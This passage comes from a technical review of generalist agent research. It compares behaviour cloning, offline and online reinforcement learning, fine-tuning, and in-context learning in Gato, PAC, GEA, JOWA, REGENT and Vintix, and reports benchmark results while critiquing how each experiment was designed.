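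The paper reports that PAC outperforms Gato, but 21 of the 28.5 points between Gato and the tuned PAC were already present when the critic did not influence the actor's choices. Springenberg and colleagues suggest that the new network may explain this gain, and learning to predict returns may also have improved the layers that the actor and critic share. The increase from 84.6% to 87.7% is the cleanest measure of what acting on the critic's values adds, and the confidence intervals of those two scores overlap. Tuning α added more, but the tuned version uses whichever setting worked best on each dataset.

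The results on robot-arm tasks in simulation show when the critic matters. These are success rates:

| Task | In the recordings | Cloning successful episodes | Cloning all episodes, with an unused critic | PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting gears onto pegs | 97% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Building towers | 75% | 64.0% | 71.3% | 69.3% |
| Building pyramids | 75% | 64.0% | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| Stacking two objects | 28% | 17.0% | 11.0% | 55.0% |

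Acting on the critic's values made almost no difference when the recordings mostly showed success. When they mostly showed failure, PAC succeeded about twice as often as the policy that produced them, while both cloned students succeeded less often than that policy. Filtering out the failures helped only a little. These results match the theory that offline reinforcement learning helps most when the recordings are imperfect.

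On a real arm doing the same kind of stacking, the tuned PAC succeeded 69.8% of the time, while a model that cloned all episodes succeeded 7.1% of the time. Springenberg and colleagues conclude that PAC far exceeds what cloning can learn from this data. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they don't report results for a model that cloned only the successful real-robot episodes. They also had PAC collect new attempts, added these to the data and trained it again. After three rounds of this, it succeeded 93.2% of the time.

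A network can start with cloning and switch to reward later. One trained with α at 1 for three million updates, and then at 0 for three million more, reached 61.9% on the real arm. The two methods also scaled similarly. Springenberg and colleagues trained networks from 32 million to 988 million parameters and found that PAC earned higher returns than cloning for the same computation, with a gap that widened as computation grew. By their fitted curves, the best network size grows about 8 times for PAC and about 7 times for cloning when computation grows 10 times. So the poor scaling that Lee and colleagues saw is not a general feature of offline reinforcement learning, though PAC needs recordings with rewards, which can be hard to obtain.

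### New levels of familiar games

The experiments so far tested agents on the tasks they had learned. The 16 Procgen games generate each level from a number, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) used 200 levels for training and 100 new ones for testing. It trained six offline methods on the same million steps of play, recorded from PPO agents trained online.

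Plain behaviour cloning did best on both the training levels and the new ones. It beat three offline reinforcement-learning methods, including CQL, as well as a Decision Transformer and a transformer that cloned without return conditioning. The cloning transformer nearly matched plain cloning on the training levels but fell clearly behind on new ones. Both learn by cloning, so the weaker generalisation comes from something about the transformer or its use of past steps. This is relevant to Gato, although these networks are far smaller.

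Cloning still came first when Mediratta and colleagues mixed the expert recordings equally with play by an earlier version of the PPO agent that scored half as much. They had expected the worse data to change the ranking. When they trained and tested on a single level with mixed recordings, however, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning on most games, which confirmed that their versions of the methods worked in the usual setting.

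At least two differences in the data may explain why these results appear to contradict those of Kumar and Springenberg. First, the mixed Procgen recordings averaged three quarters of the expert's return, whereas the stacking policy in the PAC data failed 72% of the time, and imitating mediocre players harms cloning less than imitating bad ones. Second, the Procgen recordings spread a million steps over 200 levels, or about 5,000 per level, so a value estimate can compare different actions in only a few situations. In the single-level test, each level had 100,000 recorded episodes.

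The methods may also be at fault. Mediratta and colleagues point out that researchers developed them on single environments, and Kumar and colleagues needed several changes to make Q-learning work on many games at once. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* examines why offline reinforcement learning often does worse than imitation. It separates three possible causes: learning the values, turning them into a policy, and getting that policy to work in new situations. More recently, *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) argues that the structure of a method's pessimism about unfamiliar actions matters more than the amount.

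Every offline method, including cloning, did worse than the PPO agents that produced the recordings, on both training and new levels. However, PPO and the offline methods trained on different data. PPO learned from its own play, including its mistakes, while the offline methods had a million steps from the finished agent. In the experiment on data variety, PPO trained for 25 million steps per game.

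Increasing the recordings from one million to ten million steps on the same 200 levels helped only slightly and didn't close the gap. But spreading one million steps over more levels, up to 100,000, clearly improved scores on new levels for all the methods tested.

Mediratta and colleagues found a similar ranking on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. With 452 human shopping sessions as training data, the cloned agent scored higher on new descriptions than agents trained with two offline reinforcement-learning methods, and it bought exactly the right product more often.

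### Online learning, from the start and after imitation

Online reinforcement learning on many tasks at once avoids the limits of fixed recordings, but the agent has to learn good play by trial and error. Lee and colleagues trained one online agent on all 41 Atari games for about four billion steps, roughly as many as their recordings contained. It reached a median of 68% of human level, below their return-conditioned transformer, but outscored the transformer on 13 games, including Bank Heist (1,070 against 5) and Video Pinball (85,351 against 1,008).

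That comparison favours the transformer because its recordings came from specialist agents that had already explored each game separately, and because it had 200 million parameters while the online agent had 10 million. A lower score for the online agent therefore doesn't show that learning from reward is worse than learning from recordings.

Several more recent papers on learning many tasks by reward use world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) uses them to plan across many tasks, and *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) divides the model into modules. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) applies multi-task reinforcement learning with such models to simulated humanoids. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasizes the internal description of the situation that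 tasks can share. World models can also learn from recordings, as in *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), which trains one on a mixture of random, mediocre and expert Procgen play and tests the method on new levels.

An agent can also copy first and learn from reward afterwards. Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024), in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, did this with GEA, an agent for robot arms, household robots, games and phone apps. They started from a 7-billion-parameter language model that could already process images, and trained it to imitate 2.2 million successful trajectories from experts, scripts and people. They then trained it on reward in three domains with PPO, while continuing the imitation training on all domains at a tenth of the weight.

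The reward stage improved all three domains. The tests used new houses for the household tasks and new levels for Procgen:

| Domain | After imitation | After imitation and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a named object in a house | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| Planning household tasks from instructions | 15.5% | 50.0% |
| Procgen games, expert-normalised | 36.1% | 44.0% |

The expert for picking up objects, which was given the object's exact position relative to the robot's hand, succeeded 81.0% of the time in new houses. After imitation alone, GEA trailed this expert by about 20 points, perhaps because the recordings contain few recoveries from mistakes. After PPO, it matched the expert using only camera images. Imitation left a smaller gap on placing objects, for which GEA had no reward training. There it succeeded 93.5% of the time, against 95.5% for an expert with the same kind of extra information.

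Reward-based training may explain only part of the jump in household planning. During the PPO stage, Szot and colleagues also let the agent see the last 16 images in that domain, up from three. The tasks require searching for objects, so a longer memory should help on its own. On Procgen, GEA had already reached 36.1% through imitation, above the best earlier score of 25% that Szot and colleagues list, so only the last 8 points of its gain came with the reward stage.

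A separate experiment on picking up objects compared ways to improve a smaller version of the student, which started with a 57% success rate. Online PPO raised this to 83%. Szot and colleagues also had the student collect 10,000 attempts, about half of them successful. Training it to clone the successes made it worse, as did offline reinforcement learning on all the attempts. Offline reinforcement learning also had access to the rewards, so rewards alone cannot explain PPO's success. PPO had the advantage of generating new attempts as the student changed.

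PPO also needed the imitation stage. When Szot and colleagues applied it directly to the original language model, the resulting agent performed worse than the student trained by imitation. This fits the difficulty of learning from scratch. An agent that rarely succeeds gets little useful reward, while a student that already succeeds half the time has many successes and failures to learn from.

Reward-based training on some tasks can worsen performance on others. GEA's average over the domains without reward training rose slightly, from 69.5% to 70.5%, but its human-normalised Atari score fell from 40.3% to 32.7%. Szot and colleagues still rank it above Gato on Atari, at 32.7% against 31%, but the two scores are not comparable because Gato's is relative to its experts. They suggest using reward-based training on every task that has a fast simulator, which would include Atari, but this would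 not help with tasks such as operating a real robot, where practice is slow and expensive.

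## New tasks learned by further training on demonstrations

Trial and error on a real robot is slow and expensive, so engineers often fine-tune a trained agent on a few demonstrations of the new task instead, usually with the same loss as before. The earlier training has helped only if the agent needs fewer demonstrations to learn the task than an untrained network of the same design.

### Gato's four held-out tasks

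Reed and colleagues excluded all data for four tasks from Gato's training set. The tasks were swinging up a pole hinged to a cart (Control Suite), fitting a part onto a peg (Meta-World), collecting green apples before a gold one (DeepMind Lab), and Atari Boxing. To save computation, they used the 364-million-parameter version of Gato. They pretrained one copy on all the remaining data, one on data from the new task's domain only, and one on text and images only. A fourth copy started from random weights.

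For each task, they took the expert's 2,000 best episodes, drew 1,000 at random, and cut these down in stages to 100, 10, 5, 3 and 1. They did this three times. Each copy then trained for 10,000 steps on one of these sets. The table compares the pretrained copies with the untrained one and with each other.

| Held-out task | Pretrained on everything | Pretrained on the same domain | Pretrained on text and images |
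|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Best | Second | No benefit |
| Assembly | Best | Close second | Worse than no pretraining |
| Apples | No better than same domain | Close to the maximum reward of 19 | Some benefit |
| Boxing | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining |

The reported scores somewhat overstate performance because each is the best average over five successive tests. The network played 10 test episodes every 100 training steps. A network trained on one demonstration episode therefore also played 1,000 test episodes, and their rewards were used to select which version of the network to report.

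Earlier training in the same domain helped on three of the four tasks. This is a modest kind of transfer, since the assembly task uses the same robot arm as Gato's other Meta-World tasks, and the apple level is one of 255 from the same 3D world.

Comparing the copy trained on everything with the copy trained on one domain is the better test of transfer between unlike domains. The copy trained on everything did better on the cart and pole and, by a smaller margin, on assembly. Training on text and images alone gave no benefit on one of these tasks and did harm on the other, so text and images don't explain the advantage. It probably came from other control tasks, perhaps from the many other simulated bodies and arms in Gato's data, but Reed and colleagues did not test which recordings mattered.

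Training on text and images did help with the apple task in DeepMind Lab. Reed and colleagues suggest that the scenes there look natural enough for a network to benefit from having learned to caption photographs. The cart and assembly arm tasks supplied only numerical readings, so that skill did not apply to them.

Pretraining did not help on the Atari game Boxing. Reed and colleagues think this is because its screen looks too different from the other data. But one of the pretrained models that did worse had trained only on Atari games, so this explanation is incomplete unless Atari games also look too different from one another. Reed and colleagues also cite earlier work that found transfer between Atari games difficult because the games differ in visuals, controls and strategy. A pretrained network might therefore start with behaviour that it has to unlearn.

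The untrained copy's win is more striking because the fine-tuning settings probably did not suit it. All copies used a constant learning rate of 0.00001, about a twentieth of the peak rate in pretraining, which is reasonable for adjusting a trained network but slow for training one from scratch. Still, this result comes from a single game, and other researchers have found transfer between Atari games.

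### Ten episodes of block stacking

Gato adapted much better to new block shapes, which were also closer to its training data. Its stacking data consisted of about 387,000 successful attempts in simulation and 15,000 on the real arm, all of which placed the red block on the blue one. Five sets of three blocks had shapes that never appeared in this data. Even without fine-tuning, the full-size Gato stacked these blocks on the real arm in 24.5% of attempts with one set and 66.5% with another.

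Reed and colleagues then fine-tuned Gato on recordings of an expert stacking the new shapes. Ten episodes were enough for Gato to match the expert, both in simulation and on the real arm. With 100 or 1,000 episodes it beat the expert, and with 5,000 its performance fell slightly.

In these runs, Reed and colleagues no longer restricted the data to successful stacks. They conditioned the network on each episode's return, which gave Gato a way to do better than the average recording, so plain copying doesn't account for all of these results.

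In simulation, larger versions of the model needed fewer episodes to adapt, and the 79-million-parameter version was clearly worse than the other two. The 364-million-parameter version overfitted when it had only one episode. Reed and colleagues take the trend with size to mean that a larger network can make better use of what it learned from diverse data.

The Gato paper's comparison of pretraining data complicates that account. Among the 364-million-parameter models, the one pretrained only on stacking did best overall. It matched a baseline trained by offline reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on a single episode, and outperformed it with more. Even a model pretrained only on the Control Suite beat the one pretrained on everything, both before fine-tuning and after extensive fine-tuning. Pretraining on Gato's hundreds of other tasks therefore hurt performance on stacking, at least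 at this size.

### Blue on green

In a harder test, the robot had to put the blue block on the green one. Neither the task nor the block shapes had appeared in Gato's earlier training data. A person steered the arm with a 3D mouse to record 500 demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. Reed and colleagues also mixed in some simulated demonstrations of the new task, which worked best when they made up 10% of the training data.

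The fine-tuned Gato succeeded in 60% of its attempts on the real arm. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%.

The gap shows how much Gato's earlier training helped, but it doesn't show that Gato worked out a new goal. At 400 time steps per attempt, the human demonstrations supplied the right movement for about 200,000 time steps. Minimising the loss trained the network to reproduce those movements, just as it had earlier with the movements for stacking red on blue. A network can reduce this loss by learning to approach a different colour, without representing the finished stack as a goal.

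The network trained only on the demonstrations failed in a way that fits this explanation. It consistently moved towards the blue block, and occasionally it picked the block up and placed it on the green one, but it almost never left a stable stack. The demonstrations were enough to teach it which block to go for, but not the fine control needed to grip, align and release a block. Gato had already learned that control from some 400,000 stacks, so fine-tuning mainly had to teach it to apply the skill to new colours.

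To test whether Gato can infer a goal, the experimenters would have to withhold the demonstrated movements, for instance by showing it only a picture of the finished stack. The experiment also doesn't show that training on many tasks helped Gato, because Reed and colleagues didn't compare it with a network trained only on red-on-blue stacking. Their simulation results suggest that such a network might have done as well or better.

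### Five held-out Atari games

Lee and colleagues tested transfer within Atari. They trained their Multi-Game Decision Transformer on 41 games and held out Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner, which they chose to cover different kinds of play. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each held-out game on 1% of that game's recordings, or roughly 500,000 time steps. As in the main training, these recordings included a DQN agent's unskilled early play, so they were not demonstrations in the usual sense.

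The fine-tuned transformer did best on all five games, ahead of CQL with and without pretraining and three methods that first learned to describe the screen and then cloned the recorded actions. Among transformers with 10, 40 and 200 million parameters, the larger ones did better after fine-tuning, while large CQL networks did sharply worse.

Neither result shows how much pretraining helped. The only network in the comparison that wasn't pretrained used a different method, CQL, and a different architecture. Without a transformer trained from scratch at each size, the size trend could mean either that bigger networks transfer more or that they learn better from any data.

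Kumar and colleagues provided the missing kind of baseline in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*. On the same five games and share of data, their pretrained Q-learning network scored 45% higher than an identical network trained from scratch. It also beat the pretrained decision transformer and one that had not been pretrained. They kept only the layers that process the image and reset the rest, so the network retained how to read Atari screens but not how to play.

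Pretraining also helped with altered versions of familiar games, such as Breakout with most of its bricks invisible or Freeway with faster traffic. After 3 million frames of online practice, the pretrained network outscored a DQN agent that had practised for 50 million. But none of the pretrained networks did well in a preliminary attempt to learn an entirely new game, Space Invaders, online. Kumar and colleagues suspect that learning from recordings doesn't teach an agent how to explore.

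A later test used a hundredth of the data. *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (2024) introduces JOWA, a transformer that learns to predict both what the game will do next and how much each action is worth, and looks two steps ahead before it acts. JOWA and its rivals trained on 15 games. They then learned each of five others (Pong and Ms. Pac-Man again, plus Gravitar, Robotank and Yars' Revenge) from 5,000 time steps of expert-level play, about as many as four full games contain. The scores below are interquartile means, normalised to a DQN expert:

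| Student | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| JOWA, pretrained | 64.7% |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer, pretrained | 37.7% |
| Scaled Q-learning, pretrained | 35.5% |
| Behaviour cloning, pretrained | 20.5% |
| JOWA, not pretrained | 18.1% |

The cloned student was trained most like Gato, and its pretraining seems to have helped very little. It beat the untrained JOWA on Ms. Pac-Man and Yars' Revenge but lost to it on the other three games. On Gravitar, both did worse than random play. The small benefit from pretraining fits Gato's failure on Boxing and suggests that networks learn more that transfers to new tasks when they also have to predict rewards, returns or the next screen.

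The comparison puts cloning at a disadvantage, though, because the pretraining data again included beginners' play. JOWA without pretraining also had ten times as many training steps on each new game as the pretrained students, and the comparison didn't include a cloning network without pretraining.

On Pong, the untrained JOWA scored 8.8 points, 73% of the way from random play to the DQN expert. Without this baseline, the same score from a pretrained student could look like impressive transfer, when the game is just easy to learn from a little good play.

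Larger versions of JOWA scored higher, as had larger versions of Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer. JOWA's versions with 40, 70 and 150 million parameters scored 49.8%, 60.3% and 64.7%. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, examined networks that predict Atari games but don't play them. When each network learned a single game, increasing its size improved predictions for some games and worsened them for others, but when one network learned 26 games together, increasing its size improved predictions for all of them. This is evidence that training on dissimilar games together can make training more stable, but Kim held out no games, so it doesn't show that a network will learn a new game faster.

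### How little data is a little?

The experiments are easier to compare with all amounts of data converted to time steps and playing time, because "ten episodes" is far less than "1%", though it sounds like more. The stacking robot takes 20 steps per second, and the Atari agents take 15, because they act on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 60 frames per second.

| Experiment | Data for the new task | Time steps | Playing time |
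|---|---|---|---|
| Gato, new block shapes | 10 episodes | 4,000 | 3 minutes |
| JOWA and rivals, each new game | About 4 games' worth | 5,000 | 6 minutes |
| Gato, blue on green | 500 human demonstrations | 200,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer, each new game | 1% of the recordings | 500,000 | 9 hours |

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer had 125 times as much data for each new game as Gato had for the new blocks. But before its three minutes of new data, Gato had already trained on the equivalent of about 2,200 hours of stacking other blocks, so a robot may not learn an unrelated task as well from ten episodes.

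### Evidence from 2026

Outside researchers cannot repeat Gato's four-task test exactly because they don't have its weights or data, though some have fine-tuned JAT as a baseline for a newer agent. In the closest recent counterpart to Gato's test, Magne and colleagues pretrained NitroGen, their model that imitates human players, with one game left out. They then fine-tuned it on that game and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same data with the same amount of computation.

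Pretraining raised the task success rate by 10% on a top-down roguelike and by 25% on a 3D action role-playing game, averaged over different amounts of data. These gains are relative, so a 25% improvement would raise a success rate of 40% to 50%. Magne and colleagues attribute the larger gain on the role-playing game to their training data, which contained more games like it.

NitroGen's largest improvement, 52%, was for combat in the role-playing game, with 30 hours of fine-tuning data. Navigation improved by 25%, and tasks that depended on mechanics specific to the game improved by only 5%. Gato's results followed much the same pattern. Pretraining helps with the parts of a new task that resemble old ones, and the student must learn the rest from the new data.

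Fine-tuning can also destroy skills. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on demonstrations of picking up objects, its success rate at placing them fell to 0%. It also followed instructions less well, and in one example it picked up a green cube when told to take the purple one. Adding recordings of the model's own attempts at other tasks, made before fine-tuning, to the fine-tuning data preserved the old skills and even improved picking, although many of those attempts had failed.

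Reed and colleagues did not report whether Gato could still stack the red object on the blue one after it was fine-tuned to stack blue on green. RoboCat's designers used fine-tuned copies to collect data for the generalist's next round of training, so that they would not have to rely on a fine-tuned copy for everything.

Skills that robots learn from fine-tuning can also be fragile. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) tested eight robot policies that had been trained further on 6,600 episodes. The tests varied the objects, the background, the instructions, or a mixture of these, and all eight policies did worst on the mixture. An agent that controlled the robot directly was given one annotated demonstration per task instead of the 6,600 episodes. It succeeded between 44.2% and 50.8% of the time across these changes and outperformed all eight policies on the mixture. It had more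 trouble with long tasks and tasks that required high precision.

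## New tasks attempted without further training

An agent whose weights stay fixed can adapt to a new task only through its input. Reed and colleagues tried this with Gato by prompting it with demonstrations. In early tests on new environments, Gato did not perform significantly better with a prompt than without one, so they turned to fine-tuning.

The researchers blamed the agent's poor results on new tasks on its short context window, which holds only about three seconds of an Atari game. In tasks where each image takes more than 100 tokens, the window holds fewer than ten timesteps. A clip that short can't show the agent how to complete a new task, though it may identify one the agent already knows.

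Gato's training may also have contributed. Its training prompts always came from tasks in the training data, so it never had to learn new behaviour from a prompt. Later experiments provide some evidence for both explanations.

### Training on several demonstrations at once

Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, compared two transformers on MiniHack, a collection of dungeon tasks based on NetHack. Both learned from expert play on 100,000 levels of one task, but one trained on single trajectories and the other on sequences of several trajectories from the same level. Each then attempted a different task, a labyrinth, with one expert demonstration of it in the input. Since both had the demonstration, the gap in their results comes from how they were trained: the transformer trained on sequences of several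 trajectories averaged a return of 0.78, and the other −0.32.

The larger version of this system, the multi-trajectory transformer (MTT), learned 12 Procgen games and then played four others: Climber, Jumper, Ninja and Plunder. Its scores rose as Raparthy and colleagues added demonstrations to the input. In further MiniHack tests, more training tasks, more data and larger networks all improved its use of a demonstration.

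The demonstrations came from the same level that MTT had to play, so in a fully predictable game, an agent could succeed by replaying the recorded button presses in order. Raparthy and colleagues therefore made the games unpredictable with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes ignores the new button press and repeats the previous one. They also tested a simple program that looks for an identical situation in the demonstrations and copies the action taken there. MTT beat this program on the new MiniHack tasks, but the two did about equally well on Plunder.

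### Retrieve and Play, and REGENT

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, tested a method they call Retrieve and Play, which has no trained policy. At each step, it searches a few demonstrations of the new task for the situation most like the current one and takes the action the expert took there. It compares sensor readings for a robot arm and, for Atari, sets of 512 numbers that a standard image-recognition network produces from the screen.

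REGENT combines this program with a transformer. The transformer receives the 19 most similar recorded situations, each with the expert's action and the preceding reward, followed by the current situation. This avoids Gato's problem with long demonstrations, because only the relevant moments have to fit in the input. REGENT then mixes the copied action with the transformer's own prediction:

π_REGENT = e^(−10d) · π_copy + (1 − e^(−10d)) · π_transformer,

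where d is the distance to the nearest recorded situation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At a distance of 0.02, the copied action gets 82% of the weight. At 0.3 it gets 5%, and the transformer is almost entirely in charge.

REGENT's transformer learned from 145 environments: 52 Atari games, 45 Meta-World tasks, 39 BabyAI tasks and 9 MuJoCo bodies. Sridhar and colleagues took 100,000 timesteps of each from JAT's public recordings. For every recorded situation, they retrieved similar ones from other episodes of the same task and trained the transformer to predict the expert's action from the situation and these retrieved examples. REGENT has 139 million parameters, compared with JAT's 193 million.

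The held-out set had five Meta-World tasks, five Atari games and two MuJoCo bodies. The table gives average expert-normalised scores for the Meta-World tasks and three of the Atari games (Alien, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong). The agents had between 25 and 100 demonstrations of each Meta-World task, and between about 10,000 and 25,000 timesteps of each game.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Retrieve and Play | 47.3% |
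| REGENT | 60.2% |
| REGENT, fine-tuned | 63.3% |
| JAT, trained on REGENT's data | 1.9% |
| The same JAT with retrieved examples in its input | 16.5% |
| The same JAT, fine-tuned | 2.9% |
| JAT, trained on all its data | 4.0% |
| JAT, trained on all its data, then fine-tuned | 5.2% |
| Network trained only on the new demonstrations | 0.4% |

REGENT averaged 74% on the arm tasks but only 37% on the three games. The game average leaves out Space Invaders and Star Gunner, whose long episodes were difficult for every method. Scores also varied widely between games. Retrieve and Play reached 68% to 82% on Ms. Pac-Man, perhaps because its mazes don't change from one game to the next, but at most 18% on Pong and 5% on Alien.

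Retrieved examples helped JAT even though it had never trained with them, but only on the arm tasks, where its average rose to about 26%. This partly supports Reed and colleagues' explanation, since JAT was trained much like Gato and made some use of demonstrations once the relevant parts fitted into its input. REGENT's far higher score suggests that training a network to use retrieved examples also matters.

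But REGENT's transformer relies on the copied action. Sridhar and colleagues report that without the mixing formula, REGENT did no better than random play in new environments. The transformer seems to have learned to improve on a copied action, which is easier than working out a new task from 19 examples.

### Did fine-tuning really fail for JAT?

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that JAT struggles in new environments even after fine-tuning. However, they fine-tuned it only lightly, with three passes over the demonstrations at a tenth of the pretraining learning rate. With 25 demonstrations of an arm task, each pass covered 2,500 timesteps. The network trained only on the new demonstrations also had just three passes, so its result of 0.4% is weak evidence of how much a network could learn from them.

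A second fine-tuning method, which adjusts a small set of parameters, ran for 1,000 updates and raised the average for the version of JAT trained on all its data from 4.0% to 14.3%. That version reached about 60% on one arm task, inserting an object by hand. JAT can therefore learn from these demonstrations, but much less than REGENT does without any change to its weights.

The JAT trained on REGENT's data also did poorly on its own training tasks, averaging only 28% on Meta-World and 13% on Atari, so its failure on new ones is hardly surprising.

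### Why copying the nearest action does so well

Before fine-tuning, Retrieve and Play beats JAT by more than 40 points, but only Retrieve and Play has demonstrations of the new task. The gap mostly measures the value of those demonstrations.

It also suggests that recordings can easily cover many held-out tasks. A Meta-World episode lasts 100 steps and the arm starts in much the same place each time, so after a few dozen demonstrations, most situations the arm gets into resemble a recorded one. A high score on such a task is weak evidence that an agent has understood it, because a search program with no knowledge of the task gets about halfway to the expert's score. An agent's lead over Retrieve and Play is a better measure of how much its earlier training helps. REGENT leads by 13 points.

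On the two new MuJoCo bodies, REGENT lost its lead over Retrieve and Play, averaging 0.8% against 16.4%, so the transformer's changes to the copied actions made performance worse. Fine-tuning raised REGENT to 17.1%, about level with Retrieve and Play's simple copying. REGENT had trained on only nine bodies, which is probably too few to learn how control carries over from one body to another.

Sridhar and colleagues also prove a limit on how far REGENT can fall below its expert in tasks with discrete actions. If an episode has H steps with a reward of at most 1 each, and D is the distance from the recordings to the most isolated situation the task allows, the loss is at most

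min{H, H²(1 − e^(−10D))}.

The second term shrinks as demonstrations cover the possible situations more closely. But for a 100-step task, it drops below the trivial limit of 100 only if every possible situation lies within about 0.001 of a recorded one. The bound confirms that coverage helps, but it doesn't explain REGENT's scores with a few dozen demonstrations.

A separate version of REGENT, trained on 12 Procgen games, played the same four new games as MTT. These are the game scores with four demonstrations:

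| Game | MTT | Retrieve and Play | REGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 1.9 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Jumper | 4.7 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Ninja | 4.1 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Plunder | 2.5 | 8.3 | 12.3 |

Retrieve and Play beat MTT, a transformer with 310 million parameters, on three of the four games. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Raparthy and colleagues had cut MTT's games off at 200 steps, while REGENT and Retrieve and Play could continue to the end. MTT needed the cutoff because it puts whole demonstrations in its input, which fills up quickly. Sridhar and colleagues, who took MTT's scores from the earlier paper, think the cutoff is why MTT scored close to random play on some games.

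*RICL* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) added REGENT's mixing formula to an existing vision-language-action model for a physical robot. The model was trained on 400 demonstrations of picking up and placing objects, so that it would learn to use retrieved examples. Given 20 demonstrations of each of eight new tasks, such as pushing down a toaster's lever, it completed 31.25% of its attempts. The original model, which had no demonstrations to draw on, completed 2.5%. The researchers also tried Retrieve and Play, which copies the nearest recorded action, on three of the simpler tasks, but its success rate was so low that they dropped it from the rest. Copying works less often on a physical robot because camera images vary with lighting and clutter, and a small error in a grasp can ruin an attempt.

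The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) covers REGENT and many methods that let a robot imitate a task from one or a few demonstrations.

### Copying how an expert learned

All of these agents need someone to demonstrate the new task. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer that improves through its own trial and error instead. Their method, Algorithm Distillation, copies the recordings of a reinforcement-learning agent from its first clumsy attempts to its last skilled ones. The loss is

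L = −Σ log P(a_t | o_t, h_{t−1}),

where a_t is the learner's recorded action, o_t is its current observation, and h_{t−1} contains its earlier observations, actions and rewards, including those from previous episodes. This is still behaviour cloning, but the student copies a policy that changes as the history gets longer.

In a test called Dark Room, an agent searches a 9 by 9 grid for an invisible goal. It sees only its own coordinates and gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal. Early in a recorded history, the learner wanders, but after finding the goal a few times, it goes there more directly. To predict these later moves, the network has to infer the goal's location from the earlier rewards. In a new room, the network's own attempts replace the recorded history. By predicting what a learner would do next, the network searches for the goal and returns to it after finding it.

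Laskin and colleagues compared this with a model of the same design trained only on expert play, much as Gato was. That model failed to explore and learn in most of the tests. Expert play doesn't include examples of searching, which was also the problem with BabyAI's scripted bot. In another Dark Room experiment, they filled each model's context with play from a half-trained agent. The model trained on expert play continued at roughly that agent's level, while the one trained on learning histories improved until its play was nearly optimal.

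Training on learning histories may also reduce the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. A beginner hasn't yet found the goal, so its first moves contain no information about where the goal is. A network trained to copy beginners is therefore unlikely to learn to treat its own first moves as evidence of the goal's location.

In a harder version of the room, the student has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of positions appeared in training, but the student still came close to optimal play on mostly unseen combinations. In a 3D maze that it saw through images, it came within 13% of a comparison agent that had learned online for a billion steps. It also learned new tasks in fewer steps than the algorithms it had copied. Those algorithms had spread their practice over as many as 100 parallel copies of the agent,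 so improvement per step was faster in a single copy's history than across the whole group.

The student learned near-optimally only when its context covered two to four episodes. Many of Gato's raw recordings also came from agents that were still learning, but the return filter removed the weakest episodes, the input left out rewards, and the context was often shorter than an episode. Any of these could have prevented Gato from learning to improve by trial and error.

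Episodes in Laskin and colleagues' rooms and maze lasted only 20 to 50 steps, so several fit into the context. Most games and robot tasks take much longer. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) addresses this by repeatedly compressing older experience into a fixed-size memory. The resulting method generally matches or beats the original with a much shorter context.

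The new tasks in these experiments were also similar to the training tasks. The goal was in a different place, but the room, the controls and the kind of reward were the same.

### Vintix: trial and error on 87 tasks

Recording complete learning histories for many tasks takes a lot of resources. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) introduced a substitute made by recording a trained agent while gradually reducing the randomness in its actions. The recording progresses from random to skilled play, so it looks like a learning history even though the agent doesn't learn during it.

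Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, extended this to continuous actions with the formula

a = (1 − ε) · a_expert + ε · u,

where u is a random action and ε falls from 1 to 0. Suppose the expert's torque is 0.8 and the random one is −0.4. The recorded torque is 0.2 when ε is 0.5, and 0.68 when ε is 0.1.

Vintix, a transformer with 300 million parameters, learned to predict the next action in recordings generated for 87 tasks: 45 from Meta-World, 16 simulated industrial control problems, 15 tasks for a pair of simulated hands, and 11 MuJoCo tasks. It represents each timestep as a single token, so its context of 8,192 tokens holds about 80 Meta-World episodes.

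On its training tasks, Vintix started with an empty context and a mediocre score, and came close to its experts' scores over repeated episodes. It scored higher than JAT and REGENT on Meta-World and MuJoCo. That comparison favours Vintix, because Polubarov and colleagues measured its score after it had finished improving, at the best number of episodes for each task.

The improvement has at least two possible explanations. Vintix may use the rewards to work out which task it faces and which actions work. Alternatively, it may be imitating the fall in noise in its training data, which followed a fixed schedule regardless of the rewards earned. A network can predict such data partly by estimating how much noise remains and predicting slightly less in the next episode. Its own scores would then rise over time even if it ignored the rewards. Testing Vintix with the rewards removed or scrambled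 would help to separate the two explanations.

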